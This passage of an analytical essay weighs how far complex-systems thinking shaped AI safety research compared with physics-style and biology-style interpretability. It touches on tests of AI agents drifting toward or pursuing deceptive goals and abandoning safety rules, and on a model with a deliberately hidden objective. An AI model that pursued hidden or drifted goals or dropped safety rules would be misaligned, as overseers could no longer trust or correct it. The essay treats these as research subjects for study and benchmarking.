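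Representation engineering is harder to judge because Hendrycks has described its origins differently over time. In their 2025 article for AI Frontiers, he and Hiscott present it as the approach that suits complex systems. In the abstract of the original 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues say that they draw on cognitive neuroscience, and they do not mention complex systems. They take the contrast between circuits and populations of neurons from a 2021 article by David Barack and John Krakauer, then add that it reflects broader discussions about explaining complex systems. (John Krakauer later co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*, so the two fields are not entirely separate.)

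Zou and colleagues make their strongest appeal to complexity in an appendix. Citing Leveson, who developed STPA, they argue that changing one underlying mechanism can have diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of a system, and that safety engineers therefore tend to work from the top down. In the same appendix, they recommend research on both mechanisms and representations, a milder position than the 2025 advice to scale down research on mechanisms.

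Hendrycks had already argued against reductionism in 2022, so the complex-systems motive came before this research. But other researchers were developing similar methods without it. Kenneth Li and colleagues had edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful. Alex Turner and colleagues wrote a series of posts that began with an AI agent solving mazes, then published a way to steer language models by adding the difference between two sets of activations. Their paper came out in August 2023, two months before the one by Zou and colleagues.

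Zou and colleagues cite this work and say theirs differs because it combines reading with control and trains models on their representations. People would have steered models this way anyway, but without the framing, researchers might have developed the broader programme later or with less emphasis on training, so the framing deserves partial credit, shared with neuroscience.

### Experiments that owe more to other fields

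The framing's link to *Utility Engineering* is weak, even though Hendrycks co-wrote the paper. Mazeika and colleagues mention a long-standing speculation that "sufficiently complex AIs" might form goals that nobody programmed, citing earlier work by Hendrycks. Their methods come from other fields. The formula that turns utilities into probabilities of choice goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. From decision theory, they borrowed a test of whether the value a model puts on a gamble equals the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. To change a model's political preferences, they trained it to match a simulated citizens' assembly, an idea from research on democracy.

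The hypothesis doesn't particularly support crediting the framing either. AI safety researchers had long debated whether capable agents would come to act as if they were maximising a single utility function. Complex-systems thinking more naturally suggests that a model has several competing sets of preferences, as in the Prague group's description of a person. Chawla and colleagues, two of whom work at a complex-systems institute, tested that idea by looking for multiple rankings inside one model. Their study more plausibly came from the framing than *Utility Engineering* did.

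The framing also deserves little credit for the goal-drift tests. Arike and colleagues say they were concerned about agents already in use and about whether a model could pursue a deceptive goal through a long task. They based their approach on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent when that helps predict its behaviour. Their distinction between buying the wrong shares and failing to sell them comes from psychological research on acts and omissions. They use the phrase "complex systems" when explaining Dennett's idea, without appealing to complexity science.

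One part of their experiment is more closely connected to complex-systems thinking. They included the goal-switching test to look for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal. This resembles the maxim that goals inside the system come first, and they cite a 2023 paper by Hendrycks and others for it. But people can also notice this in ordinary life without a theory of systems. For example, a miser who starts saving for security can come to value the money for itself.

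The follow-up study has a much clearer debt to Arike's original code. Menon and colleagues reused the simulation and thank Arike for making the code public. Without it, their experiment would have taken longer or looked different. The goal-drift tests have no comparable connection to complexity science.

### What a count of papers can measure

If the framing were guiding a lot of research, we might expect some of that research to carry its name. The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety sorts a year of work into research agendas, and none is named after complex systems. It lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, and 33 under reverse engineering, both of which are biology-style. Learning dynamics, which includes the search for phase transitions during training, has 14. Two agendas on aligning multiple AIs, one for theory and one for tools,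 have 12 each.

The missing complex-systems label is weak evidence that such research is absent. The reviewers group work by shared methods, aims or social ties, so complex-systems research can appear under other names. For example, "Aligning what?" includes the Prague group's work on hierarchical agency. Adding up the papers listed under each agenda would not give a reliable total, since one paper can appear under several.

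The counts measure activity, and they do not even measure effort very well. The reviewers list three outputs for pragmatic interpretability and 13 for "Aligning what?". By their staffing estimates, the first had at least ten people per output and the second had fewer than one.

The counts are an even weaker measure of value, since a paper that finds a tool useless adds as much as one that finds it useful. Sparse coding had the most outputs of these agendas in the year that Google DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. The reviewers also say that they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write papers about. This puts a subject such as hierarchical agency at a disadvantage, because writing a clear introduction to it has been part of the difficulty.

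The review also contains errors. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. In the section on neglected approaches, a commenter from the company AE Studio found that the three listed outputs had correct links but titles that matched no real paper or post. A critique listed in the same section didn't seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had invented the titles and could not tell how many other sections had the same problem. The count may still be right, since the links to the three outputs were correct. Quite a few errors of this kind would not close the gap between 44 and 12, but they might close the gap between 14 and 12.

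### Three programmes and four tests

A better comparison uses the best work from each programme. The table gives one example for each of the four ways research can be actionable.

| Test | Complex-systems research | Physics-style research | Biology-style research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction that could fail | Shai and colleagues calculated a fractal pattern of beliefs, then found it in a transformer. | Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for over-optimisation on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held at 60,000. | Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude reached "Austin", then changed the answer to "Sacramento" by replacing the Texas features. |
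| Method | STPA gives analysts a step-by-step procedure for finding hazards in an AI company. | Engineers can find the best learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. | Researchers trace which features lead to an answer, then suppress or replace them to test the explanation. |
| Measurement | Two numbers, the pull of the majority and an agent's own leaning, describe how a group of agents forms an opinion. | The local learning coefficient marks stages in a network's training. | A linear probe scores how likely a request is to be harmful. |
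| Changed decision | Singapore's guidance asks companies to test how their agents behave together. | Developers use scaling laws to choose the size of a model and the amount of training data. | Google DeepMind's team cut back basic research on sparse autoencoders after comparing them with probes. |

Every cell in the table has an entry, so the critics are wrong if they mean that complex-systems research has produced only maxims. But the entries differ in how much they help with alignment. Shai and colleagues studied very small artificial processes, while a linear probe can already check requests to a working model. The numbers that describe group opinion come from a model of magnets, so physicists could also take credit for them.

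All three programmes are weakest in the bottom row. Companies can follow Singapore's guidance without making any model safer, because it does not specify what test result should stop a release. Scaling laws have changed some very expensive decisions, but mainly decisions about how to build more capable models. DeepMind's decision was a sensible response to evidence, but that evidence was the disappointing results of one biology-style tool.

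The table omits representation engineering because that work belongs in two columns. It is biology-style by definition, since researchers find patterns in a trained network and intervene on them, but it can also be partly credited to the complex-systems framing. If circuit breakers counted as complex-systems research, they would be a stronger entry than STPA in the methods row, because researchers have measured how often circuit breakers prevent harmful answers.

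Judging programmes by their best example also favours those that publish more. If each output has a 5% chance of being outstanding, a programme with 44 outputs has a 90% chance of producing at least one outstanding result, while a programme with 12 has a 46% chance, even though the average quality is the same.

### One problem, several approaches

Comparing several approaches on the same problem, with an agreed measure of which answer is better, would avoid some of these difficulties. A participant proposed this under Ammann's dialogue with Habryka, wanting something far more systematic than the existing one-off contrasts between complexity economics and ordinary economics. Another participant wanted the same for AI risk. AxBench came close, but it compared ways of detecting and steering concepts within one model, so it did not include most complex-systems research.

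A suitable problem would be to forecast whether a group of 100 AI agents will abandon a safety rule. Each team would get the same models and computing budget, and could experiment on groups of up to ten agents. Complex-systems researchers could measure how strongly an agent follows the majority and calculate the group's tipping point. Physics-style researchers could fit a curve to the failures of small groups and extend it to large ones. Biology-style researchers could look for activity inside single agents that precedes rule-breaking. The organisers would add a simple baseline, which assumes that a large group breaks the rule as often as a single agent does, and an approach that could not beat it would add nothing on this problem.

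Each team would state a probability p that a given group will abandon the rule. The organisers would then run the group and record an outcome o, which is 1 if it abandons the rule and 0 if it does not. The score for that forecast is

(p − o)²

and the team with the lowest average wins. Suppose seven groups in ten abandon the rule. A team that said 70% every time would score 0.21. A team that said 90% every time would score 0.25, the same as a team that always said 50%, so the score penalises overconfidence as well as ignorance.

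The comparison would need about 140 cases to reliably distinguish an approach that predicts 80% of them correctly from one that predicts 65%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. The organisers should also ask each team for one change to the agents or their instructions, then measure how much it reduces the failure rate. A team that forecasts well may still propose poor remedies, just as linear probes in AxBench were good at detection but poor at steering.

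The choice of problem could decide the winner. A problem about groups suits complex-systems researchers, so the organisers should add at least one about a single network, such as finding an objective deliberately hidden in it. If different approaches won on different problems, a funder would learn where to use each, which is more useful than an overall ranking.

Some supporters of complex-systems thinking would object that a fixed score covers only the dangers the organisers already had in mind. The participant who wanted this for AI risk was also interested in what people using each approach notice and how they criticise the other approaches. An earlier round could test this by having each team list what might go wrong with a planned deployment. Independent judges would later check which problems occurred and how many warnings were false alarms.

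The person who proposed the comparison expected it to take a lot of software engineering. Some of the materials already exist, including the trading simulation from the goal-drift tests and the model with a hidden objective that Sheshadri and colleagues released.
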